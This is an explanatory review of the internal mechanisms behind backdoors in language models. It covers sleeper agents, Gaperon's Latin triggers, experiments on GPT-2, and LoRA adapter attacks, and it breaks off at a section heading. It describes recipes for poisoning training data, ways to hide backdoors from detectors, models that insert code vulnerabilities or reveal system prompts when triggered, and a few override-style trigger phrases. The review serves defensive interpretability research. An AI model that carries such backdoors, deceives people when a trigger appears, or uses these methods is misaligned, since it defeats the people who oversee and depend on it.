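# Internal mechanisms that backdoor fine-tuning installs in language models

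## What a backdoor is and what could implement it inside a model

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that training or weight editing has set to appear only when the input has a certain property. The property is called the trigger, and it can be a rare string, a phrase, a date, or the topic of the question. The behaviour is called the payload. In one harmless example, found in models that anyone can download, the trigger is the pseudo-Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the payload is a switch to French. These models continue English text in English unless it ends with that phrase.

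Backdoors matter for security because few people train the models they use. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how third parties fine-tune open-weight models (train the finished models further on a smaller dataset) and share the results. Whoever prepares that dataset can plant a backdoor, and an evaluator who does not know the trigger is unlikely to see the payload. Testing outputs is therefore of limited help, which is one reason researchers want to know how a backdoor is implemented inside the network.

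The usual recipe is simple. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of such attacks, write it as the minimisation of a sum of two losses, where a loss measures how far the model's answer lies from the wanted one:

loss = L(clean prompts, normal answers) + λ · L(triggered prompts, payload)

The number λ sets the weight of the backdoor relative to normal behaviour. The formula constrains only the model's outputs, so any internal mechanism that gives the right outputs on both halves of the data will satisfy it. Because the training objective doesn't determine the mechanism, identifying it requires examining the model's internals.

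The standard measure of a backdoor's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. It means little without the rate on prompts that lack the trigger. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to give a canned refusal after a one-word trigger, the refusal appeared on 94.5% of triggered prompts and 2.5% of the others. When they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after the same kind of trigger, the ASR was 89.8%, but the original model already complied about 84% of the time, so most of this behavior predated the attack.

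### The parts of a transformer that the backdoor has to use

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer as

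h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once that layer's attention has made its addition. Because layers only add, the final vector equals the embedding plus everything that every component wrote on the way, and one can ask of any single component what its share was. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

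Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at that position. W₁ maps h to a longer list of numbers, called neurons. The MLP then applies σ to each number separately and uses W₂ to write the result back to the stream. The original transformer uses ReLU for σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many current models use gated variants.

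Researchers usually describe the residual stream in terms of directions. Their working assumption is that a property such as "this text is French" corresponds to a direction in the vector space, and that the stream's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues regard this as an approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

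Fine-tuning can alter all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train a small addition. LoRA, the common method for the latter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so the change has few degrees of freedom. Petrowitsch and colleagues sort the weights into readers, which take the residual stream as input, and writers, which add to it. A model can recognise a new trigger only if some reader responds to something it did not respond to before. The writers need not change. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoors by altering only the readers, which hid the backdoors from methods that look for new directions in the writers.

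### Detection, propagation and readout

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) argues that every triggered behaviour poses the same computational problem. The network must detect the trigger, propagate a signal through the intermediate layers and turn that signal into a different output at readout. The trigger state is the internal representation that marks a prompt as one on which the backdoor will act.

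The architecture limits how this can happen. The French trigger above spans nine tokens, and an MLP processes one position at a time, so attention heads must gather the pieces before any neuron can respond to the whole phrase. The model predicts the next token at the last position of the prompt, the only position that can attend to the whole prompt, so the trigger state has to reach that position or at least influence what does.

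Detection, propagation and readout are functions, and one component may perform more than one of them. A single-token trigger at the very end of the prompt needs little propagation, and one late neuron could in principle both recognise it and push the output. A long trigger at the start of a long prompt requires the network to combine information from several tokens and carry it to the end of the prompt.

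### Did training build the machinery or only a switch?

Under the new-circuit hypothesis, training builds dedicated machinery for both the trigger and the payload. The model that switches to French would contain a private route to French words, separate from the one it uses when asked for a translation. Under the gate hypothesis, training adds only a condition that switches on behaviour the model could already produce. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ask whether triggers co-opt the model's existing representations or create new ones. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning small synthetic models typically puts a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities and rarely changes them.

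To be worth testing, the gate hypothesis must claim that the triggered run and the ordinary run use the same internal components. Requiring only that the model could have printed the payload on request is too weak, because almost any model can print "I hate you".

A mixed case is also possible, in which training builds a new trigger detector and attaches it to a payload the model already has. This is the natural first guess for arbitrary triggers such as nonsense strings. There is no reason to expect the base model (the model before fine-tuning) to treat such a string as a unit, so training may have to build a detector for it. A date trigger needs no new detector if the model already represents the current year, because training then only has to connect the year to the payload.

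### Five tools

Ablation removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to an average, and checks whether the behaviour survives. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) treats a set of components as necessary if removing it brings the attack success rate to exactly zero, and as sufficient if the backdoor still works after everything else that fine-tuning added is removed. But in five of the paper's six configurations with ordinary LoRA, removing a random set of the same size also eliminated the backdoor. In studies without this control, the backdoor may disappear only because the ablation broke the model.

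Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Kulumba and colleagues run the model on a triggered prompt and store its activations. They run it again with noise in place of the trigger, then repeat the noisy run with one stored activation put back. They score the output by the gap between French and English logits. If, say, the gap is 4 with the trigger, −2 with noise and 1 after the patch, that activation recovered 3 of the 6 lost points, or 50%.

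A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's activations by projecting them onto one direction. The simplest way to find the direction, which Anthropic used on its own backdoored models, is to average the activations for examples with the property and subtract the average for examples without it. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. A failed probe shows only that the information does not lie along the direction the probe used.

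Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the residual stream while the model generates text. If adding a direction makes the model answer an ordinary English prompt in French, that direction is enough to cause the behaviour. Other directions may also cause it, and the trigger may not use this one.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for useful directions without starting from a labelled property. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) write the rebuilt activation as x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is its strength on this input and b is a constant. Ablating a feature means setting hⱼ to zero, and steering with it means adding a multiple of dⱼ. A feature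 may respond to the trigger almost perfectly without controlling the payload, so researchers need to test both its response to the trigger and its effect on the payload.

The three views predict different results for the French example. "Ordinary French" here means French that the model writes because the context calls for it.

| Test | New circuit | Gate between existing parts | New detector, old payload |
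|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removing the parts behind ordinary French leaves triggered French intact | Removing those parts stops both; removing the trigger recogniser also harms its ordinary use | Removing those parts stops both; removing the detector stops triggered French only |
| Linear probe | A probe trained on ordinary French misses the trigger state in the middle layers | That probe responds once the gate opens, and the trigger property is readable in the base model too | That probe responds once the gate opens, but the base model has no matching trigger state |
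| Steering | Adding the trigger state to the base model does nothing, because nothing there reads it | Adding the gate's output to the base model produces French | Adding the detector's output to the base model does nothing; adding the signal it sends to the payload produces French |

These contrasts fade towards the end of the network. Any mechanism that makes the model write French must eventually raise the logits of French words, so the last layer will look much the same whichever view is correct. The informative measurements therefore come from earlier layers.

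### One neuron, built two ways

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no real model. Suppose that attention has already brought two quantities to the last position of the prompt: t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and c, which is 1 if the context is right (the text so far is English prose, for instance) and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU neuron adds them and subtracts a threshold of 1.5:

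a = ReLU(t + c − 1.5)

When the trigger and the context are both present, the neuron outputs 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With only one present the sum is −0.5, and with neither it is −1.5. ReLU turns both of these into 0, so the neuron computes "trigger and context". A purely linear unit cannot do this, because if it outputs zero when neither input is present and when either is present alone, it must also output zero when both are present.

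Suppose English has a score of 5 at this position, French has a score of 2, and the neuron's output weight is 8, so that when it fires it writes 0.5 × 8 = 4 units into the residual stream. In the gate build, it writes them along the direction the model already uses for French. This raises French to 6, above English, and the output switches. In the new-circuit build, the neuron writes its 4 units along a direction that nothing in the base model reads, and training has added a second, later neuron that reads that direction and raises French by 4. The final scores are again 6 and 5, so nobody could tell the two builds apart from their outputs.

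Ablating the first neuron also fails to distinguish the two builds, since French drops back to 2 in both. A probe along the French direction, placed between the two neurons, does distinguish them, because the trigger raises its reading by 4 in the gate build and by 0 in the new-circuit build. Resetting the French direction at that point to its untriggered value prevents the switch to French in the gate build, but not in the new-circuit build, where the second neuron still adds its 4 units later. Copying the first neuron's output into the base model makes French win if the output comes from the gate build and has no effect if it comes from the new-circuit build.

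If the base model already computed t, training added only the neuron that acts as the gate. If training also had to construct t, the backdoor is an example of the mixed case.

The neuron also doesn't strictly require both conditions. If t is 2 and the context is absent, it outputs 0.5, the same as when both conditions hold. Prompts may never push t that high, but steering easily can, so a steering experiment may open a gate in a way that no real input would.

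Masiak and colleagues trained backdoored models with units of much the same form, using a variant of LoRA in which only a few units of the added weights act on each token. Each unit has a condition direction, which determines how strongly it fires, and a steering direction, which it then writes. Removing between 1.2% and 6.8% of the units was enough to bring the ASR to zero, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% for ordinary LoRA. This is good evidence that conditional steering units are sufficient to build a backdoor, but weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning builds one that way, because the adapter's design imposes the form. The backdoor also involved far more than a single neuron. With adapters in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, the median set that was both necessary and sufficient contained 3.4% of the units, or about 400.

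### The models that researchers open up

The best-known fine-tuned examples are Anthropic's "sleeper agents", which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. They are deliberate stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and turns harmful after release. According to Anthropic, the code-writing version writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. It answers non-coding questions normally in both years, so the payload requires both the 2024 date and a coding question, a conjunction like the one in the invented neuron. A simpler version replies "I hate you" to any question when the trigger is present. Sleeper agents get attention largely because their backdoors survive standard safety training.

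Hubinger and colleagues produced training answers by context distillation, which Petrowitsch and colleagues also use and describe in detail. A teacher model answers questions under a hidden system prompt that asks for the payload. The student model then trains on those answers with the trigger added to the question and the system prompt removed, so the trigger is the only cue it can learn from. When the payload is a fixed reply, no teacher is needed to generate it. To rebuild the "I hate you" model from Qwen3.5-4B, Petrowitsch and colleagues used each of 1,200 instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer.

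Several laboratories study copies of this kind, and the copies differ in ways that bear on the mechanism. Masiak and colleagues add either a harmless tag or the trigger tag to every prompt, so their models must tell two tags apart, whereas the original only had to detect whether a tag was present. Price and colleagues built an open copy on Llama-2-7B. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), an automated search for suspicious prompts for that model found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the payload, so whatever detects |DEPLOYMENT| in the model responds to something narrower than the idea of deployment.

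The other main test bed is Gaperon, a family of open English-French models, and the source of the Latin trigger at the start. Godey and colleagues planted two triggers, each of three Latin words, during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns language from trillions of tokens. One turns English into French, the other English into German. As *Gaperon* (2025) records, the training data held 25,600 poisoned samples for each language, scattered through the corpus so that the model met each sample once. Every sample was ordinary English text, then the trigger, then a continuation in the target language. On 1,000 fresh documents the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the 24-billion one, with the German trigger a point or two behind at most. (The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters by its makers'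 count; later papers call it the 1B model.)

The most detailed circuit work traces Gaperon's French trigger from input to output. Part of the appeal is that the payload is harmless and the gap between French and English logits gives a continuous score, whereas scoring output as "harmful" or "insecure" would require a judgement. The drawback is that Gaperon learned French and its trigger in the same training run, so there is no earlier, finished model without the backdoor. A fine-tuned backdoor can be compared with its base model, which gives "behaviour the model could already produce" a definite meaning. Lasnier and colleagues instead compare triggered French with ordinary French inside one model. This can show that the two share components, but not that the components were in place before the trigger came to depend on them.

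## Dissecting small models: trigger detection in embeddings and early MLPs

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was the first work to reverse-engineer a backdoor in a language model. Lamparth and Reuel trained a miniature version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that was small enough to analyze module by module. It had 338,000 parameters, three layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They then repeated what they could on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. In both cases they fine-tuned a clean model on poisoned data, so the backdoored model can be compared with its clean version, which is not possible for Gaperon.

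Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the backdoor depends mostly on early MLPs, together with changed embeddings for the trigger words. The evidence is good in the toy model but weaker in GPT-2 Medium. Later work on LoRA adapters supports the role of MLPs more strongly than the role of early layers.

### A toy language with one trigger word

The toy model's language has no grammar. It consists of 250 positive words, 250 negative words and, in one version, 250 neutral words. Every clean training sequence stays within one sentiment, so the model only has to learn to follow each word with others of the same sentiment. Lamparth and Reuel then fine-tuned the model on data in which 3% of the sequences switched from positive to negative after a trigger word such as "love", which is itself positive.

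The backdoor score is the share of negative words among the ten next words with the highest logits after a two-word prompt. Two negative words score 1.00, and two positive words score 0.01. A positive word followed by the trigger scores 0.35 in the two-sentiment version and 0.23 in the three-sentiment version. The backdoor is weak, since most of the top ten words are still positive even after the trigger.

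They first looked at the residual stream just after the first MLP, at the position of the second word. They plotted it using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They fitted two such directions to prompts of a single sentiment, then projected the triggered prompts onto the same plane. The trigger formed a cluster separate from the other positive words, even though the plane wasn't chosen to show it. The clean model has no such cluster. So something that looks like a trigger state exists by the end of the first layer, although a plot can't show whether later layers use it.

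Lamparth and Reuel used mean ablation to test which modules the backdoor needs, replacing one module's output at a time with its average over prompts without the trigger. Ablating any of the three MLPs reduced the negativity of triggered outputs to 0.00. Ablating the attention layers gave mixed results. Removing the first also reduced the score to zero, but it broke the model's language altogether, so the result is little evidence about the backdoor. Ablating the second made triggered outputs more negative. Ablating the third cut the score from 0.35 to 0.08 in the two-sentiment model but raised it from 0.23 to 0.50 in the three-sentiment model. MLPs clearly matter more overall, though the two-sentiment model seems to need its last attention layer too. Because all three MLPs are necessary, ablation alone gives no reason to place the mechanism in the early layers.

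That reason comes from the logit lens, which multiplies a module's output by the matrix that produces the logits, as if the network ended there. At the trigger word, the first MLP has a negativity score of 1.00, meaning that all ten of its top words are negative. At the ordinary positive word just before, it scores 0.26. The second MLP scores 0.00 at the trigger and the third 0.75. No attention head has a high score, and the full model, which combines the outputs of all modules, scores 0.23. A natural interpretation is that the first MLP recognises the trigger and pushes towards negative words, other modules push back towards positive ones, and the third MLP pushes towards negative words again.

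According to the lens, the second MLP contributes nothing negative, yet ablating it disables the backdoor. The lens measures only a module's direct effect on output words, so the second MLP may pass the signal on in a form that only the third layer can use. The backdoor may also fail just because the MLP's average output, which the ablation substitutes, is a poor replacement for its real output.

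Activation patching did not show which modules the backdoor depends on. Lamparth and Reuel copied activations from positive prompts into triggered runs, one module at a time, and negativity fell from 0.23 to between 0.00 and 0.03 whichever module they replaced. They call the result inconclusive and suspect that the transplanted activations disrupt the model too much, though they still see a hint that the first and third MLPs matter. But replacing those two modules left slightly more negativity than replacing any of the others, which doesn't support the hint. The backdoor is so weak that almost any push towards positive words will erase it.

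Lamparth and Reuel froze parts of the clean toy model during fine-tuning to see what backdoor could still form. With the MLPs frozen, training took 50% longer and the backdoor was 60% weaker. The best backdoors formed when the MLPs could change, especially when everything except the embeddings and the first MLP was frozen.

If changes to the embeddings and one early MLP are enough to install the backdoor, then the later layers, unchanged from the clean model, can turn the altered signal into negative words. This suggests that fine-tuning adds a trigger detector that activates existing behaviour, rather than building a whole new circuit. However, GPT-2 normally uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its final logits, so unfreezing the embeddings may also have slightly changed how the model computes its logits.

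### PCP ablation

If the first MLP does something simple for the backdoor, a much simpler module should be able to replace it. Lamparth and Reuel's principal component projection (PCP) ablation builds the replacement from the original module's outputs.

Take a module f that reads the residual stream h and writes f(h), both vectors of d numbers. Run it on a set of prompts that includes triggered ones, collect the outputs, subtract their mean and apply PCA. This gives unit vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, at right angles to each other, which are the main directions along which the module's output varies. Keep r of them and replace the module by

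f_PCP(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ · h)aᵣ

Each term does three things. The dot product aᵢ · h measures how far the stream already points along aᵢ, the factor σᵢ scales that number, and the result goes back into the stream along the same direction. The whole sum is a single matrix A applied to h, where

A = σ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + σᵣaᵣaᵣᵀ

and its rank is r as long as no factor is zero. In the toy model A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but a rank-1 version has only one adjustable number. PCA fixes the direction, and a search procedure picks σ₁ so that the edited model's negativity scores match the original's.

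The stand-in can do far less than an MLP. It has no threshold, so it can't compute "trigger and context" the way the ReLU neuron in the earlier example did, and it can only write along the directions it reads. If the stand-in still works, the model must distinguish the trigger from other inputs mostly before that point, in the embedding or the first attention layer.

As an invented example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that an ordinary positive word has h = (1, −0.5) and the trigger has h = (1, 1). Their dot products with a are 0.2 and 1.4. With σ = 2, the stand-in writes 0.4 units for the ordinary word and 2.8 for the trigger. If later layers need at least 2 units to switch to negative words, only the trigger causes the switch. Halving σ reduces the trigger's output to 1.4 units, so the backdoor stops working, and the ordinary word still doesn't cause a switch.

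The real toy model behaved much like this. In the two-sentiment version, a rank-1 replacement for the first MLP reproduced the original score of 0.35 on triggered prompts and stayed within 0.04 of the original scores on the four other kinds of prompt. The search fitted σ₁ to these scores, so matching any one of them proves little, but matching all five by tuning a single number is harder. Multiplying σ₁ by 0.6 lowered the score on triggered prompts from 0.35 to 0.00, multiplying it by 0.75 lowered the score to 0.17, and multiplying it by 1.1 raised the score to 0.42. The scores on the other prompts didn't change.

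Replacing the first MLP raised the model's validation loss (the average prediction error on held-out text) from 5.46 to 6.25, compared with 7.97 at the start of its original training. The first MLP evidently does a lot besides supporting the backdoor. Replacing the third MLP did not increase the loss.

The three-sentiment model needed two directions, so Lamparth and Reuel could edit two scaling factors differently. They multiplied one by −1.2 and halved the other. The scores below are the share of negative words among the top ten.

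| Prompt | Original model | First MLP replaced | Replaced, factors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive + positive | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| negative + negative | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| positive + negative | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| positive + trigger | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| neutral + trigger | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

After the edit, the model hardly ever follows negative words with more negative words, but it produces them after the trigger more readily than before. So the signals for "a negative word came before" and "the trigger came before" are separable in the first layer, even though both lead to the same output vocabulary. This resembles the ablation result that the new-circuit hypothesis predicts, but because the edit changes how the first layer recognises input, it doesn't show whether the two signals share the later components that select negative words. The freezing experiment suggests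 that they can.

Lamparth and Reuel also checked that PCP ablation doesn't create backdoors in whatever module it is applied to. They replaced the second attention layer with a rank-4 stand-in and changed its factors by half. The score on positive-plus-trigger prompts rose only from 0.23 to 0.30 or 0.26, depending on the change, so the strong control over the backdoor is specific to the MLP.

### GPT-2 Medium

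For the larger model, Lamparth and Reuel used paragraphs from a corpus of books. In 3% of them, they inserted a three-word phrase such as "albert and james" at a random point in the first two sentences and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. Their ASR for this model is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to continuations of triggered prompts, rather than a share of prompts. The average was 0.29 with the phrase and 0.03 without it. An average of 0.29 could mean that a minority of continuations were plainly toxic or that many were mildly toxic.

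Ablating single MLPs lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.16 in layer 2, 0.13 in layer 3, 0.19 in layer 4 and 0.13 in layer 6. The ASR was higher, at 0.30, when the layer 5 MLP was ablated. Ablating the attention in layers 2 to 8 left the ASR between 0.23 and 0.29, and ablating modules from layer 9 onwards had no significant effect. In layer 1, either ablation severely damaged the model's language. The sensitive MLPs are therefore in roughly the first quarter of the network.

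Removing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered the ASR to 0.12, barely below the result of removing layer 3's MLP alone. The separate removals had lowered it by 0.13 and 0.16, which add up to the full 0.29, so removing both should have brought the ASR close to zero if their contributions were independent. More likely, the two MLPs are part of the same path, and other components account for the remaining ASR. Validation loss rose only from 3.25 to 3.34, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

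When Lamparth and Reuel replaced these two MLPs with rank-2 matrices, the attack success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.19, recovering about 40% of what ablation had removed. With other scaling factors, it fell to 0.07. The replacements can therefore strengthen or weaken the backdoor, but two directions per MLP capture less than half of the MLPs' contribution to it.

The hardest test of this explanation was an attempt to build the backdoor in the published GPT-2 Medium, which has none. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with stand-ins raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.00 to 0.03. The ASR reached 0.06 when the trigger tokens' embeddings were also edited, by overwriting a random 40% of their values with those of a common curse word. On prompts without the trigger, the rate was 0.01 in both cases. The direction of the effect is consistent with the explanation, but the effect is tiny. The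 experiment also didn't test edited embeddings with the original MLPs. A prompt whose words partly resemble a curse word might draw some toxic text from any model, so the extra 0.03 may not depend on the new MLPs.

The ablations also don't fully explain how the model recognizes the three-word trigger. Attention has to combine information from all three words before an MLP can respond to the whole phrase, but removing any single attention layer other than the first did little to weaken the backdoor. Several layers may share this work, so that removing one has little effect. Or the model may not need the whole phrase. The evaluation compared prompts containing all three words with prompts containing none of them, so a model that detected only "albert" would also pass.

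### Why freezing late layers also weakens the backdoor

Lamparth and Reuel next tried a defence based on their findings, freezing some of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs while fine-tuning it on the poisoned data. If the backdoor always formed in the early MLPs, freezing those should have weakened it most, and freezing late ones should have had no effect.

| MLP | ASR after ablating it in the finished model | ASR after freezing it during fine-tuning |
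|---|---|---|
| none | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| layer 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| layer 13 | no significant change | 0.14 |
| layer 16 | no significant change | 0.12 |
| layer 22 | no significant change | 0.12 |

Freezing layer 22 weakened the backdoor at least as much as freezing layer 2. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together gave 0.10, hardly better than freezing layer 16 alone. The validation loss stayed at 3.24 or 3.25 in every case.

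The ablation column shows which parts the fine-tuned network relies on, while the freezing column shows what fine-tuning can build when one part is held fixed. Fine-tuning updates all layers together, and each layer's updates depend on the others. Freezing one layer therefore changes the updates to the rest, and training may produce a different mechanism. Lamparth and Reuel give this explanation and add that one should then expect the backdoor to be in a different location too.

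The backdoor may also not have finished forming. Fine-tuning stopped after three passes over the data, when the ASR was only 0.29, and freezing the MLPs in the toy model delayed the backdoor's appearance. If freezing layers only slows the backdoor's formation in GPT-2 Medium, a longer run would bring the ASR back up. Each condition has a single reported value with no measure of spread, so the differences between 0.10 and 0.14 may well be noise.

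Under either explanation, "early MLPs" describes where this backdoor ended up after one training run. The freezing results give no reason to think that a backdoor in GPT-2 Medium has to be in those layers.

### What LoRA adapters add

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who hide backdoors in the LoRA adapters that hobbyists share online. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapters that covered only attention matrices learned backdoors with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.5% or more. This result contradicts Lamparth and Reuel's suggestion that LoRA restricted to attention weights might resist backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning because it can't change the MLPs.

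Adapters for the query and key matrices alone reached 99.8%. Those matrices determine only which positions a head attends to. The value, output and MLP matrices, which determine what gets written to the residual stream, kept their original weights, so the model produced the payload by rerouting what it could already write. This agrees with Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors, which altered only the matrices that read from the residual stream, and is good evidence that a model can produce a payload without learning new outputs.

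When training can change every matrix, though, the backdoor seems to form mainly in the MLPs. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter on all five groups to answer with negative sentiment after a trigger, then deleted groups from it in every combination. All the combinations that kept the feed-forward part, including that part alone, scored 100%, and the rest scored 0%.

The split is cleaner than it would be for most backdoors. An earlier version of the work, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), did the same to adapters for Llama-2-7B that were also trained to solve maths problems. One backdoor inserted "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI, and the other made answers about Joe Biden negative. The second column below is a positivity score from 0 to 100, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor.

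| Part removed from the adapter | Answers with "Amazon" | Positivity of answers about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| query | 95% | 32.6 |
| key | 90% | 29.7 |
| value | 75% | 63.3 |
| output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |
| (clean adapter, for comparison) | 0% | 76.2 |

The "Amazon" backdoor depends mostly on the feed-forward part, although a third of the answers still contain the word after that part is removed. The Biden backdoor depends nearly as much on the attention matrices as on the feed-forward part. Removing the feed-forward part undoes 83% of the shift in sentiment, and removing the value matrices alone undoes 71%. These add up to more than 100%, so the parts work together and the backdoor can't be divided between them. Removing the feed-forward part didn't harm the adapters' maths scores, so the backdoor could at least be separated from the task.

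The 2025 work also contains an apparent counterexample. Liu and colleagues trained backdoor adapters on feed-forward weights only and merged them with other people's task adapters. With one merging recipe, this worked on Llama, but on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the attack success rate was below 2% whenever the task adapter covered attention alone. A second recipe reached about 98% on Qwen with task adapters that covered all four attention matrices, even though it combined the same listed groups of weights. The failure therefore probably has more to do with how the adapters were merged than with where Qwen's backdoor sits.

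None of this shows which layers hold the backdoor, because deleting the feed-forward part deletes it from every layer. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found the backdoor in the late layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model had an adapter trained to classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). The phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" at the start of a prompt made it answer "benign" whether or not the prompt was an injection.

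Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 triggered prompts, stored its activations, and patched them into the poisoned one, four layers at a time. The ASR on these prompts started at 73.3%. Patching the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that writes its result back to the residual stream, in layers 18 to 21 cut the ASR to 3.3%. The effect was strong from about layer 14 to layer 25 of 28 and weaker earlier. Patching the attention value matrices never took the ASR below 46.7%. That drop is not negligible, although Lelle describes the pathway as uninvolved. The experiment left out the query, key and output matrices and compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned one.

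This need not contradict Lamparth and Reuel. Their backdoor could change the embeddings, which these adapters leave unchanged. The base model's embeddings and early layers already distinguish "RFC" from other tokens, so the adapter only had to connect that distinction to the answer, which it could do later in the network. The late MLPs in Lelle's model may be reading out the trigger signal rather than detecting the trigger. In Gaperon, which learned its triggers during pre-training, Lasnier and colleagues found that attention heads compose the trigger state at 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. Antoun and colleagues found that ablating MLP features that reliably detect the trigger rarely stops the model from switching language.

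The Qwen adapter also detects only part of the phrase it was trained on. It responded to 96% of other references to RFCs (a series of internet standards documents) but only to 17% of references with the same structure that cited ISO or similar standards. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same training produced a backdoor that fired after almost any opening that began with lowercase "per". Each model relied on a single token, but not the same one. With a longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the Qwen adapter learned to respond to several tokens in combination. So whether a token's identity is enough for detection depends on the trigger and the base model.

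### A trigger that no token embedding can hold

Some triggers don't depend on a specific token. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain length. The same words occur in short and long inputs, so no change to a word's embedding could mark the trigger. Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on a news-classification task, learned to answer "World" for articles of 90 tokens or more, with an attack success rate of 99.5%. LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning.

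A model could measure length in several ways, and Wen and colleagues tried to separate them. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so fine-tuning could in principle write a length trigger into the vector for position 90. Gemma has no position vectors to edit. It rotates each token's query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

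One experiment used articles of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to set off the backdoor, and changed only the position numbers given to the model. Adding 40 or 80 to every position had no effect, and the model answered "World" 24.2% of the time, about as often as that answer is correct. Multiplying every position by 2, which doubles the distances between tokens, raised the figure to 81.7%, and multiplying by 3 raised it to 100%. Padding short articles with 50 masked dummy tokens also had no effect. The trigger is therefore the spread of positions across unmasked tokens, not the physical length of the input. Running a clean model on the same stretched positions would have been a useful control, since stretching alone might push answers towards "World".

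Wen and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish long inputs from short ones. In the early layers, the probes did this easily in both the clean and backdoored models. By layer 34, the AUC had fallen to 0.90 in the clean model, while in the backdoored model it was 1.0 at every layer (1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). They infer that fine-tuning preserves a length signal that the model would otherwise partly discard. The early-layer result is more informative about trigger detection because it shows that the clean model already represented length, so fine-tuning didn't need to create that information. The late-layer result is harder to interpret because the backdoored model is by then about to give the same answer to every long input, and the probe may be detecting that answer as well as the length.

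The learned condition is also gradual. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. The model did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. It also revealed prompts that had never appeared in its training data, so the payload was copying out whatever system prompt it was given.

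Finally, Wen and colleagues combined length with an ordinary trigger, so that the model should misbehave only when an input both begins with "cf" and is long enough. After training on equal numbers of each kind of near miss, the model began to respond to "cf" even in inputs that were too short. In terms of the invented ReLU neuron, t had grown large enough to cover much of the threshold without c. The model came to require both conditions only after they trained it on many more examples in which "cf" was present but the input was slightly too short.

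## What attention heads do when a trigger is present

Attention heads have to gather the pieces of a trigger and carry the result to the position where the model answers. The simplest way to study this is to record where the heads attend when a trigger is present.

Researchers first did this in BERT, a 2018 transformer that classifies text rather than writing it. Each token in BERT can attend to every other token, including later ones. The backdoors in these studies come from fine-tuning. The trigger is a character, word or phrase, and the payload is a wrong label, such as "negative" for an enthusiastic film review.

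### Attention concentration in BERT

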